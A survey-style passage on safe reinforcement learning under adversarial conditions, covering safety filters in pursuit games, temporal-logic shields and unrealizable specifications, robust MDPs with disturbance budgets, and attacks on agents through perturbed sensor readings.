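Training a policy by reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but the safety results then depend on which opponent the agent faced. If the pursuer on the five-point row only patrols between 1 and 3, an evader at 5 will survive a million steps, although a competent pursuer would catch it in four moves. A perfect record against a scripted opponent is therefore weak evidence about the robust feasible set. A learned opponent is a harder test but may still miss the winning strategy.

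In recent work on learned pursuit, the pursuer usually has its own safety constraint. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning in pursuit-evasion differential game*, note that an evader may lure its pursuer into an obstacle. In their simulation, a robot chasing another robot must stay at least 5 m from a moving obstacle and keep its velocity along one axis above a lower limit.

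The distance constraint is harder because it has a higher *relative degree*, the number of times one must differentiate a constraint before the agent's action appears. A force changes velocity directly, so the velocity constraint has relative degree one. It changes position only through velocity, so the distance constraint has relative degree two. Wang and colleagues therefore also limit how fast the distance margin may shrink, and tighten this limit as the margin gets smaller. They enforce it with a control barrier function, which here produces a corrective force that grows as the robot nears the distance constraint's boundary.

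The proof shows that the pursuer will respect both limits if the obstacle's speed and outside disturbances are bounded and some technical conditions hold. However, it sets no maximum on the corrective force. The car in front of the wall could always have stopped if its brakes were unlimited, so the proof leaves out the main reason a safe state can lead unavoidably to a violation. It also assumes that the evader's squared control effort, added up over all time, is finite, which excludes an evader that keeps dodging at full strength.

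The pursuer learned a strategy meant for a worst-case evader, but the evader in the simulation was scripted to head for four preset points in turn. With the safeguard, the pursuer caught the evader after 23.5 seconds and broke neither limit. Without the safeguard, the pursuer hit the obstacle at 7.07 and 10.76 seconds. The comparison covers a single scenario, so it shows that the safeguard can work but not how often it does.

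Because real motors have limited power, *TRUST-UP* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) includes a thrust limit in its safety filter for pursuing drones, but the limit rises during emergency manoeuvres. The filter is meant for any opponent whose speed and acceleration stay within fixed bounds, and it requires each drone to know where all the others are.

### Clean steps and clean games

In *MSMAR-RL* (2025), Zhao, Zhao and Li tested a safety check with a longer horizon on a simulated high-speed drone that chases another among obstacles. Coming within 1,000 m of an obstacle counts as a violation. The drone has one policy for pursuit and another for recovery. A neural network predicts the danger several steps ahead if the drone continues the pursuit, and the recovery policy takes over when the prediction crosses a threshold. The recovery policy uses an attention module to weight obstacles by urgency.

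| Version | Target caught | Steps without a violation | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step check, with attention | 61.91% | 99.02% | 80.95% |
| Multi-step check, no attention | 57.14% | 98.93% | 85.71% |
| One-step check, with attention | 47.62% | 97.56% | 38.10% |
| One-step check, no attention | 42.86% | 97.94% | 33.33% |

The one-step version with attention was almost as safe per step as the full version (97.56% against 99.02%), but it had a violation in most games, while the full version had one in about a fifth. The percentages fit 21 test games, which would mean 8 games without a violation against 17. The sample is small, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

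Zhao and colleagues describe the framework as "zero-constraint-violation", but the full version broke the constraint in four games. This may be partly because the network predicts what will happen if the drone keeps pursuing, and doesn't check whether the recovery policy can still save it. The theory also deals with fixed policies in a deterministic environment and doesn't include a worst-case opponent. The main text doesn't specify how the target drone chose its moves, so the results cover only the target used in the tests.

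### Training with the safety filter in place

A safety filter can make an agent easier to beat if the agent keeps proposing actions that the filter has to change. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated four-legged robots that race to touch down at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

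They first used a method called MAGICS to train a filter against a simulated opponent whose only objective was to make the robot fail. They then trained the robots with the filter switched on, playing against each other and earlier versions of themselves. The table compares these robots with ones whose training episodes simply ended at a violation, both in the race and in a second game where one robot attacks and the other defends.

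| Training | Race: won | Race: no violation | Attack and defence: won | Attack and defence: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episodes end at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Same, with the filter added afterwards | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

Adding the filter after training made the robots slightly safer in the race, but they won less often. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut their win rate by 22 percentage points and didn't make them any safer. Robots that had trained with the filter were safer and won more often, probably because they had learned to avoid actions that the filter would override.

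Wu and colleagues prove that this kind of training need not leave a robot open to exploitation if the filters are perfect, the strategies are fully optimised and the opponent also plays safely. They argue that a perfect filter never changes a safe action, so any better safe strategy would already have been available during training. The learned filter is imperfect, since about one race in ten still included a violation.

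They measured how exploitable each robot was by finding the strongest opponent among the policies they had trained. Against their own robots, that opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 54 to 75 points against robots trained in other ways. None of these opponents had trained specifically to beat the robot it faced, so an optimal opponent could do better.

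The team also ran the attack-and-defence game on a real robot against a human, with ten rounds in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven rounds as attacker, with two violations, and defended successfully in seven, with one violation. A robot trained by constrained policy optimization, a standard method for CMDPs, had no violations as defender but never stopped the human. Ten rounds are too few for a precise estimate. For example, eight rounds without a violation are compatible with a true violation-free rate of about 44% to 97%. The human also moved at different speeds against different robots, so the robots did not all face the same test.

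## Shields built from logical specifications

A safety margin works well for rules about distance or tilt, but many safety rules concern the order and timing of events, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds after it opens. Engineers can write such rules in a formal logic and use software to compute a *shield*, which blocks or replaces any action that breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. The software treats the environment as an opponent and sometimes finds that it can always force a violation. No shield can then enforce the rules, often because two of them conflict a few steps later.

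### Always, next and realizable

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" holds if p is true now and at every later step. "Next p" holds if p is true one step from now. For example,

always (alarm → next (pump off))

requires the pump to be off one step after every alarm. The arrow means "if … then". In this notation, the constraint that the margin must never become negative is always (g(x) ≥ 0).

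These are *safety specifications*, meaning every violation happens after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "The robot eventually reaches the door" is not a safety specification, because a robot that hasn't reached the door yet still might.

A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one run obeys it, and *realizable* if the agent can obey it whatever the environment does. Suppose the environment tosses a coin at every step and the agent must call each toss one step in advance:

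always (call = next toss).

The rule that every toss must be called correctly is satisfiable, because some runs contain only correct calls, but it is not realizable, because no policy can guarantee them. It becomes realizable if the agent may call each toss after seeing it. In the games below, the environment moves first at each step, and the agent sees that move before choosing its own.

### From a specification to a shield

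Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield for a reinforcement learning agent:

1. The engineer writes the rules in temporal logic. Software turns them into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that remembers as much of the past as the rules need.
2. The engineer describes the environment with a second automaton, which covers only what matters for safety. It must allow everything that the real environment can do, and it may allow more.
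3. The software combines the two into a *safety game*. At each step the environment chooses an observation and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks a rule.
4. The software finds the winning region with the same backward computation that gives the robust feasible set.
5. In each winning state, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in the winning region whatever the environment does next.

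Their running example is a 100-litre hot water tank. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, and the agent does not control how much. When the agent opens a valve, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear:

always (level > 0)

always (level < 100)

always ((open and next closed) → (closed two and three steps from now))

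always ((closed and next open) → (open two and three steps from now)).

The combined game has 602 states, and the software computed the shield in less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93, and it keeps the valve open until the level reaches at least 4. These limits aren't in the rules but follow from the three-second delay. An open valve can add 6 litres before it may close again, which takes the level from 93 to 99 but from 94 to 100. A closed valve can let the level fall by 3 litres before it may reopen, from 4 to 1 but from 3 to 0.

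A monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 95 litres. The level could then rise to 97 and 99 litres, and the tank could overflow in the third second because the wear rule would not let the valve close in time.

The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, it blocks an action only if an environment that fits the engineer's description could then force a violation.

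This guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the description allows, because the game counts as won for the agent as soon as the environment does something the description rules out. If the valve could actually let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the agent to open it at a level of 93, and the level could reach 102 within three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions if the shield always corrects them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues confirmed this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a two-player version of the computer game Snake. When they removed the shield after training, most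 of the policies were less safe than ones trained without a shield, even when the agent had received a penalty for every blocked action.

### Two rules that conflict one step later

A short specification can look harmless and still be unrealizable. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example in which the environment picks an integer x at each step and the agent replies with an integer y:

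always ((x < 2 → next (y > 1)) and (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

If x is below 2, the agent's next number must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the agent's present number must be smaller than x. The agent can always obey the first rule alone by playing y = 2, and the second alone by playing y = x − 1. Against both rules together, the environment wins in two steps:

| Step | Environment plays | What the rules require | Legal replies |
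|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1 | Nothing now, but y > 1 at step 1 | Every integer |
| 1 | x = 2 | y > 1 (from step 0) and y < 2 | None |

The agent's action at step 0 makes no difference. The environment can start this sequence at any time, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. A monitor that checks the rules at each step would find no violation at step 0, even though the environment can already force one.

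Testing could easily miss the conflict too. It arises only when x = 2 directly follows a number below 2, because y = 2 satisfies both rules for any larger x. If a test drew x at random from 1 to 1,000, the sequence 1, 2 would occur about once in a million steps.

The designer can repair the specification by weakening the first rule to y > 0, which makes y = 1 always legal but gives up part of the safety requirement. Alternatively, the designer can assume that x never equals 2 directly after a number below 2. The agent can then play y = 2 after a number below 2 and y = x − 1 at all other times. This keeps the safety requirement but relies on an assumption about the environment that may be false.

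### Finding attacks by unrolling

Standard synthesis can also show that a specification is unrealizable, but it does so by producing a complete strategy for the environment, which may be too large for a person to understand. Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short attack instead. They *unroll* the specification by making a separate copy of the variables and rules for each of k steps, and ask a solver whether

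there are x_0, …, x_(k−1) such that, for all y_0, …, y_(k−1), at least one copy of the rules fails.

Any requirement that falls after the last step counts as met. For k = 1, the first rule therefore requires nothing, and the agent can meet the second rule with y_0 = x_0 − 1, so there is no attack. For k = 2, the solver finds x_0 = 1 and x_1 = 2. The search starts at k = 1 and adds a step each time it fails, so the first attack it finds is as short as possible. Bounded model checking uses the same unrolling to look for errors in hardware, software and trained policies.

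Although x can be any integer in this example, the solver only needs to distinguish whether x is below 2, equal to 2 or above 2. When x = 2, the agent can make either y > 1 or y < x true, but not both. When x is above 2, the agent has the same options and can also make both true, so the environment never gains by choosing a number above 2. Rodríguez and colleagues use such reductions to turn a specification about numbers into one about yes-or-no variables, which solvers handle more reliably.

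### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The attack 1, 2 is a *fixed* attack, because the environment can choose the whole sequence in advance. Such an attack works even if the agent knows the sequence from the start. In an *adaptive* attack, the environment chooses each move after seeing the agent's earlier replies. The solver then has to answer a question with more layers:

is there an x_0 such that, for every y_0, there is an x_1 such that, for every y_1, … at least one copy of the rules fails?

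A second example from the same paper has both kinds of attack. Its rules apply at every step:

- If x < 5, then y must be greater than 9 three steps later.
- If 5 ≤ x < 10, the next y must be greater than 9 if the present y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
- If 10 ≤ x ≤ 15, then y must be smaller than x.
- If x > 15, then y must be greater than x.

The environment has a fixed four-step attack. It plays x = 0 at step 0, so y must be greater than 9 at step 3. Its moves at steps 1 and 2 don't matter. At step 3 it plays x = 10, so y must also be smaller than 10, and no integer satisfies both conditions.

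An adaptive attack needs only two steps. The environment plays x_0 = 7 and waits for the reply:

- If y_0 is negative, the next y must be greater than 9. The environment plays x_1 = 10, which requires y_1 < 10. No other number works, since x_1 = 11 would allow y_1 = 10.
- If y_0 is zero or positive, the next y can be at most 9. The environment plays x_1 = 16, which requires y_1 > 16.

(The solution printed in the paper switches at y_0 = 5 instead of 0. It fails when y_0 is between 0 and 4, because it then plays x_1 = 10 and the agent can reply with 9.)

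This attack depends on choosing x_1 after seeing y_0. An agent that knew in advance that x_1 would be 10 could play 0 and then 9, and one that knew it would be 16 could play −1 and then 17.

If the solver finds no fixed attack, the environment may still have an adaptive one. The adaptive search finds an attack of length k whenever one exists. Rodríguez and colleagues also prove that every unrealizable safety specification of the kind they study has an adaptive attack of some finite length. But that length may be greater than a solver can handle, so an unsuccessful search up to k steps does not prove that a shield exists.

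They measured solving times on eight industrial benchmarks, each in two versions. The table gives the times for the faster method, which first translates the numbers into yes-or-no variables. The translation took another 3 to 7 seconds.

| Type of attack | Steps | Specifications with an answer | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 16 of 16 | 8 to 14 seconds |
| Adaptive | 10 | 16 of 16 | 6 to 89 minutes |
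| Adaptive | 20 | 8 of 16 | 8 to 109 minutes |

Industrial specifications can easily need 100 steps. If one rule has a deadline of 0.2 seconds and another a deadline of 20 seconds, the model needs 0.2-second steps, and it takes 100 of them to cover the longer deadline. For specifications like these, the search can rule out fixed attacks over the whole period but adaptive attacks only over the first few seconds.

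### A drone in the wind

Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a simulated drone that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. At every step, the wind can move the drone by up to 0.6 units along each axis, and the drone can correct by at most 0.5. The wind can therefore push the drone at least 0.1 units closer to an obstacle along each axis, however the drone steers.

Rodríguez and colleagues found both a fixed and an adaptive attack. In the fixed attack, the wind pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In the adaptive attack, the drone recovers from the first gust, but a stronger gust from the opposite direction then drives it into an obstacle. They conclude from the fixed attack that the specified wind is too strong for the drone, and from the adaptive attack that the specification lets the wind change direction unrealistically fast.

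An engineer could respond by lowering the wind limit in the specification. With a limit of 0.5 or less, the drone could cancel every gust it measures and stay where it is.

### Shields for continuous movement

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues choose from a finite list of actions, but a robot can usually turn by any angle and move any distance within its limits. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build shields for such continuous actions and check before deployment that the shield will have a safe action in every possible situation. They tested the shields on a simulated robot that navigates unknown surroundings with a lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to obstacles in a fixed set of directions. Without a shield, the trained agent reached its target in 98.1% of episodes and collided in 1.2%.

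The collision rules limit each movement based on the lidar readings. For example, the robot may not turn right if an obstacle is within the area that the largest right turn would sweep. These rules cover only the next step, which is enough here because the simulated robot has no momentum and can always obey them by standing still.

Standing still doesn't get the robot to its target, though, and with these rules alone the agents often moved back and forth until time ran out. Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating an action in the same place within a set number of steps. Positions and actions count as the same if they fall into the same cell of a grid. The added rule can make the specification unrealizable, because the robot may already have used every action that doesn't cause a collision. The table shows how many of 500 test episodes left the robot with no allowed action.

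| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The version with 100 remembered steps and 30 action cells never failed in these tests, but the logical check showed that it is unrealizable. The check is worth running because 500 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

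With a realizable shield, four trained agents that had collided in 1% to 4% of test runs no longer collided. Kim and colleagues also tested an agent without access to the lidar, and it collided in 78% of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero and raised the agent's success rate from 22% to 40%. The rule against repetition raised the success rate further, to 47%, and replacing each unsafe action with the safe one closest to the agent's proposal raised it to 69%.

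In these last two versions, however, the agent without lidar access still collided in about 1% of runs. The shield did use the lidar, but some obstacles lay between the beams. The safety proof assumes that the readings show every obstacle in the robot's way, so it doesn't cover these cases.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

On a slippery floor, every action may carry some risk, so a shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe could block them all. Probabilistic shields block only the actions that are too risky. For each action, Könighofer and colleagues compute the lowest probability of a violation within the next k steps that the agent can achieve if it takes that action. Their shield blocks the action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest available action. The safest action is therefore always allowed, even if it is dangerous.

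They do this calculation while the agent is running, between two decisions, so they don't have to analyse every state in advance. But the calculation has a finite horizon, and they acknowledge that the agent may therefore still reach a state where every action is likely to lead to a violation. They recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between two decisions, but the braking examples show that this may not be enough.

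Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present software that adds probabilistic shields to standard training programs. It calculates

risk(x, u) = sum over x' of P(x' | x, u) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from x'),

where P(x' | x, u) is the probability that action u leads from state x to state x'. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky ones. When the environment contains an adversary, the last factor assumes that the adversary does as much harm as it can.

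The risk of an action can cover an unlimited future, but it is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterward. An agent that keeps taking risks can therefore accumulate a total risk above the threshold over an episode, just as it can under a per-step limit. A threshold of zero prevents this build-up, provided the agent has an action with no risk.

Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in MiniGrid, a widely used library of small grid worlds, to which they added slippery floors and adversaries. In the first test, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls small. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but continued to fall into the lava throughout training.

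In the second test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary, and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent earned little reward and kept getting caught. These results are averages over five training runs.

The adversary in this test followed a fixed patrol route, while the shield assumed that the adversary could make any available move. The test therefore shows that an agent can still learn its task under such a cautious shield. The guarantee against an adaptive opponent comes from the calculation alone and requires an accurate model. The software currently has to list every state of the model individually, so it works only for small models.

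### When the rules or the environment change

A robot exploring unknown terrain discovers new obstacles, and each one adds a safety rule. Computing a new shield after each discovery may take too long, and preparing one in advance for every combination is impractical, since 20 possible obstacles have about a million combinations. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) prepares one shield for each rule beforehand and combines them while the robot is moving.

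The combined shield allows only the actions that all the separate shields allow, and this can leave no action at all. For example, if a robot must go left or right at a fork, and one shield forbids left while another forbids right, the robot has no allowed action. The method removes such dead ends, then any action that could lead to one. It repeats this until every remaining state has an allowed action. In the robot experiments, preparing the shields took a few minutes. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

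Even a correct new shield is no use if the robot is already in a state from which that shield can't keep it safe. Corsi and colleagues avoid this by treating everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as an obstacle. The current shield then keeps the robot within sensor range, and the robot switches only once a new shield can keep it safe from the state it is in. They prove that the robot will stay safe and always have an allowed action, as long as the obstacles don't move.

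An assumption about the environment can also be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a standard example, a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. One rule requires the pump to be on one step after the water is high. Another requires it to be off one step after a sensor detects methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the pump has to be both on and off at the next step.

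Their method monitors the assumptions while the agent runs. When one fails, the method weakens it to fit what has happened and checks whether the rules are still realizable. If they aren't, it computes a strategy by which the environment can force the agent to break them, and uses that strategy to decide how to weaken the rules. For the mine, the new rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

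They trained agents while the assumption held and then tested them in a mine where it could fail. The agent's success rate fell from 100% in training to 0% in the test with a fixed shield built from the original rules, but stayed at 100% with the adaptive shield. Success here means obeying the weakened rules, so the pump did not necessarily run every time the water was high. A fixed controller designed for the weakened rules also succeeded 100% of the time, but its average reward was −1,018, compared with −765 for the agent with the adaptive shield.

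Georgescu and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that high water would always recede eventually. This was unrealizable because the pump cannot run while methane is present, and methane could be present forever. They had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for at least two steps in a row.

They prove that the agent always has an allowed action after a repair. This is possible because the software may weaken the safety rules until the present state satisfies them. A car that can no longer stop before a wall would also get a realizable specification, but only one that permits the crash. Which rule is weakened also matters. In the mine, dropping the methane rule would have resolved the conflict as well as limiting the pumping rule did, but it would have allowed the pump to cause an explosion.

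## What the environment is allowed to do

A worst-case guarantee fails if the designer's limits on the disturbance are too narrow, and may leave no safe states if they are too wide. These two mistakes can lie very close together. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, with

x' = x + u + d, |u| ≤ 1 and the constraint |x| ≤ 5.

Here u is the driver's correction and d is the push of the wind. If gusts can reach 1, every state in the constraint set is feasible. Even at the edge of the lane, full correction takes the vehicle to 4 and the worst gust returns it to 5. If gusts can reach 1.01, no state is feasible, because at every step the wind can push the vehicle 0.01 further than the driver can correct. If the vehicle starts at the centre, the wind needs 401 steps to force a violation, so a check over 400 steps would find none.

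### Limits on each step and limits over time

Now suppose gusts can reach 1.5. An opponent with no other restriction pushes the vehicle out of its lane at step nine. The table compares this opponent with one whose gusts may total at most 3 over the journey.

| Step | Limit of 1.5 on each gust | Same limit and a total budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
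| 4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 5.5 (violation) | 0 |

The second opponent can never push the vehicle beyond 2, however it times its gusts. A run of k gusts with total size S moves the vehicle at most S − (k − 1) from the centre, because the driver corrects by 1 between gusts. By the same formula, a driver who starts at the centre can survive any total budget up to 13.

The designer adds the remaining budget to the state so that the backward computation can use it. The vehicle can stay safe if |x| ≤ 4 with 3 left in the budget, |x| ≤ 4.5 with 1.5 left, and |x| ≤ 5 with nothing left. The driver can work out how much of the budget the wind has used up by comparing where the vehicle went with where the correction alone would have taken it.

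Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, limit the number of times the environment may depart from its normal behaviour. Let v_t(x, k) be the best worst-case reward from step t onward when k departures remain. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises the smaller of two numbers:

- the expected reward if the environment behaves normally and k departures remain
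- the lowest expected reward if it departs from normal and k − 1 remain.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of departures allowed. If the environment must choose in advance which states will behave abnormally, and the agent can't see that choice, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient general method exists.

To keep count, the agent must notice each departure. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, questions whether it can, because an agent normally observes only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. Mannor and colleagues are thinking of events the agent can see, such as storms, or outcomes that would be almost impossible under normal conditions.

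They also show how to choose the budget. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a departure, their formula gives at most five departures with a probability of at least 99%. The formula assumes independence, but a storm that affects one step will probably affect the next one too. Renewing the budget also carries a risk, because gusts can cluster around the renewal. If the wind has a new budget of 3 every ten steps, two full gusts can come at the end of one period and two at the start of the next, which takes the vehicle to 3.

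### Rectangular uncertainty

In a *robust MDP*, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. The set is *rectangular* if the opponent, often called nature, can choose the probabilities in each state independently of its choices in other states.

If nature can also choose separately for each action, the worst-case value satisfies

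v(x) = max over u of min over p in P(x, u) of [r(x, u) + γ × sum over x' of p(x') v(x')],

where P(x, u) contains the possible probabilities for the next state. This resembles the Isaacs equation, with expected reward in place of the smallest margin. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods for such sets, both in 2005.

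The equation takes a separate minimum in every state. Rectangularity guarantees that one member of the uncertainty set achieves all these minima. Without it, the worst case may set a parameter to 0 in one state and the same parameter to 1 in another. No single environment has both values, so the equation can give a value below the true worst case. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case reward of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

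Rectangularity makes a model more cautious, and the added caution can grow with the horizon. Suppose a robot must cross ten bridges in a wind that blows from either the east or the west for the whole trip. An east wind gives it a 10% chance of falling at each odd-numbered bridge, and a west wind does the same at each even-numbered one. In either wind, the robot faces danger at only five bridges, so its risk of falling is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A rectangular model lets the wind switch to the dangerous direction at every bridge, which puts the risk at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Links between states, like the constant wind in this example, are common. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that shared parameters produce them naturally, and that equations of this type then typically fail.

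Under a milder form, *s-rectangularity*, nature must choose the probabilities for all actions in a state together, before seeing which action the agent takes. The agent can then make the worst case less severe by choosing at random, because nature can't fit the probabilities to the action taken. Dynamic programming still works, though the equation changes.

### A parameter that is unknown but fixed

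An agent can learn a parameter that stays fixed, but it may have nothing to learn from one that changes at every step. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent returns to the buttons every second step. If the working button never changes, the agent presses one at random, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, its worst-case expected reward is 49.3, out of a possible 49.7. If the environment can switch the buttons before each press, the agent's best strategy is to choose at random every time, which gives an expected reward of 24.9.

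Whether the environment's behaviour is fixed or can change at each step can decide whether an agent stays safe. Suppose the vehicle in the lane may have reversed steering, and gusts can reach 0.5. If the steering direction is fixed, the driver can discover it with one full correction from the centre and then stay in the lane forever. If an opponent can reverse the steering after each correction, it can use any correction to push the vehicle outward, and it can force a violation within 11 steps.

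Treating a fixed parameter as one that changes at every step is safe, since the opponent could keep it constant. But the agent then can't use anything it learns about the parameter's value.

### Limits learned from data

Engineers can often bound the speed of a gust in metres per second, but some disturbances have no obvious unit. For example, a robot arm sliding a fried egg onto a plate may flip the egg because of oil on the spatula that its camera doesn't show. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) study robots that use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change.

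The LUCID method lets the opponent replace the network's prediction with a worse one, within two limits. The new prediction must not differ too much from the original, and it must not lead to states unlike any in the training data. Without the second limit, the opponent could produce physically impossible accidents, and the robot would become too cautious.

They set both limits by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recorded runs held out from training. For each run, they note the largest gap between the network's prediction and what happened, and they choose a limit that covers, say, 99% of runs. A new run from the same conditions then has at least a 99% chance of staying within the limit at every step. Because the method uses the largest gap in each run, the risk of exceeding the limit doesn't add up from step to step.

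Seo and Bajcsy tested this on a simulated car whose true unsafe region they could compute. In one test, the wind could push the car in any direction.

| Method | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged as unsafe | Test runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten sampled predictions | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On a real robot arm, a safety filter built with LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The 99% guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. An opponent who adapts to the robot can break this assumption, and so can the filter if it leads the robot into situations that were rare in the recordings.

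### Conditions that no policy can survive

If the limits include a condition that no policy can survive, good and bad policies score the same on a worst-case objective. For example, suppose a car is 10 m from a wall, moving at between 3 and 6 m/s, with brakes that decelerate it at between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s². The weakest brakes can stop it within 9 m from 3 m/s, but the strongest need 12 m from 6 m/s. Every policy therefore crashes in the worst case, so training against that case doesn't help the agent learn to handle the conditions it could survive.

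In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, So, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead look for the largest set of conditions that one policy can survive, while training the policy on that set. A crash may only mean that the current policy is poor, so their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, relies on safe runs and records every condition that some earlier policy has survived. It divides training between ordinary conditions, conditions not yet known to be survivable, and survivable ones that the current policy handles badly.

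In one test, a simulated hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. The method eventually started a third of its training runs near the gap and learned to stay safe there, while a competing method did not. Across the simulated tasks, it stayed safe in over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best existing method.

The approach assumes deterministic dynamics, since otherwise one safe run could be luck. It also gives the policy the value of the parameter, such as the strength of a car's brakes. Nobody knows the true set of survivable conditions in these tasks, so the scoring counts a condition as survivable only if at least one of the tested methods survived it.

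### False readings

An opponent can also change what the agent sees without acting on the vehicle. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested attackers that alter each sensor reading by a small amount. One attacker chooses false readings to maximize expected cost, and another chooses them to maximize expected reward.

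The second attack raises the policy's reward. If the policy already earns the most reward possible within its cost budget, it can earn more only by exceeding the budget, so an attack that raises its reward must make it unsafe. The attack is also hard to notice, because the agent seems to be doing its task unusually well.

In one task, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast and incurred a cost for exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. The attackers could change each reading by up to 0.05.

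| Training | Reward, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost under the highest-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561 | 0.16 | 184.04 |
| With random errors in the readings | 557 | 0.00 | 183.78 |
| Against the highest-cost attack | 506 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The highest-reward attack raised the ordinary agent's cost just as much, to 184.08, and increased its reward to 625. Training against the attacks protected this car but reduced its reward by about 10%. In another task, where the car had to drive in a circle, it reduced the reward by about 40%.

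Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TCRL* that such training still leaves agents open to attacks in which the false readings are linked across time, for example by growing steadily. An attacker that chooses freely at each step could in principle produce any linked sequence, but the attackers used in training are imperfect. Liu and colleagues' highest-cost attacker chooses each false reading using an estimate of future cost that assumes all later readings will be correct, so it doesn't plan a sequence.

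TCRL trains a network to estimate the cost of the worst action a false reading could provoke, now and at later steps, and keeps this estimate within the budget. The printed training formula takes a minimum where the definition takes a maximum, apparently by mistake. TCRL also keeps the agent's rewards from following a regular pattern over time, so that an attacker has more difficulty predicting them. This would probably do little against an attacker who already knows the reward function.

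Xu and colleagues then attacked agents in two simulated tasks with linked false readings:

| Training | Reward under attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 631 | 75.44 |
| With random errors | 600 | 72.80 |
| Against the highest-cost attack | 522 | 25.32 |
| TCRL | 709 | 3.84 |

The figures are averages over ten training runs with 50 episodes each. They vary widely, with a standard deviation of 27.69 for the cost in the third row. Xu and colleagues call their attacker worst-case, but they trained it, so a stronger one may exist.

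### Opponents that manipulate what the agent believes

An agent that learns about other people while it acts can be less cautious, but those people can mislead it. Suppose a self-driving car assigns a 50% chance that another driver will yield, and drivers who yield are four times as likely to slow down at any moment as those who don't. If the driver slows down twice, the car's estimate rises to 94%. A driver trying to trick the car can slow down twice and then accelerate into the gap.

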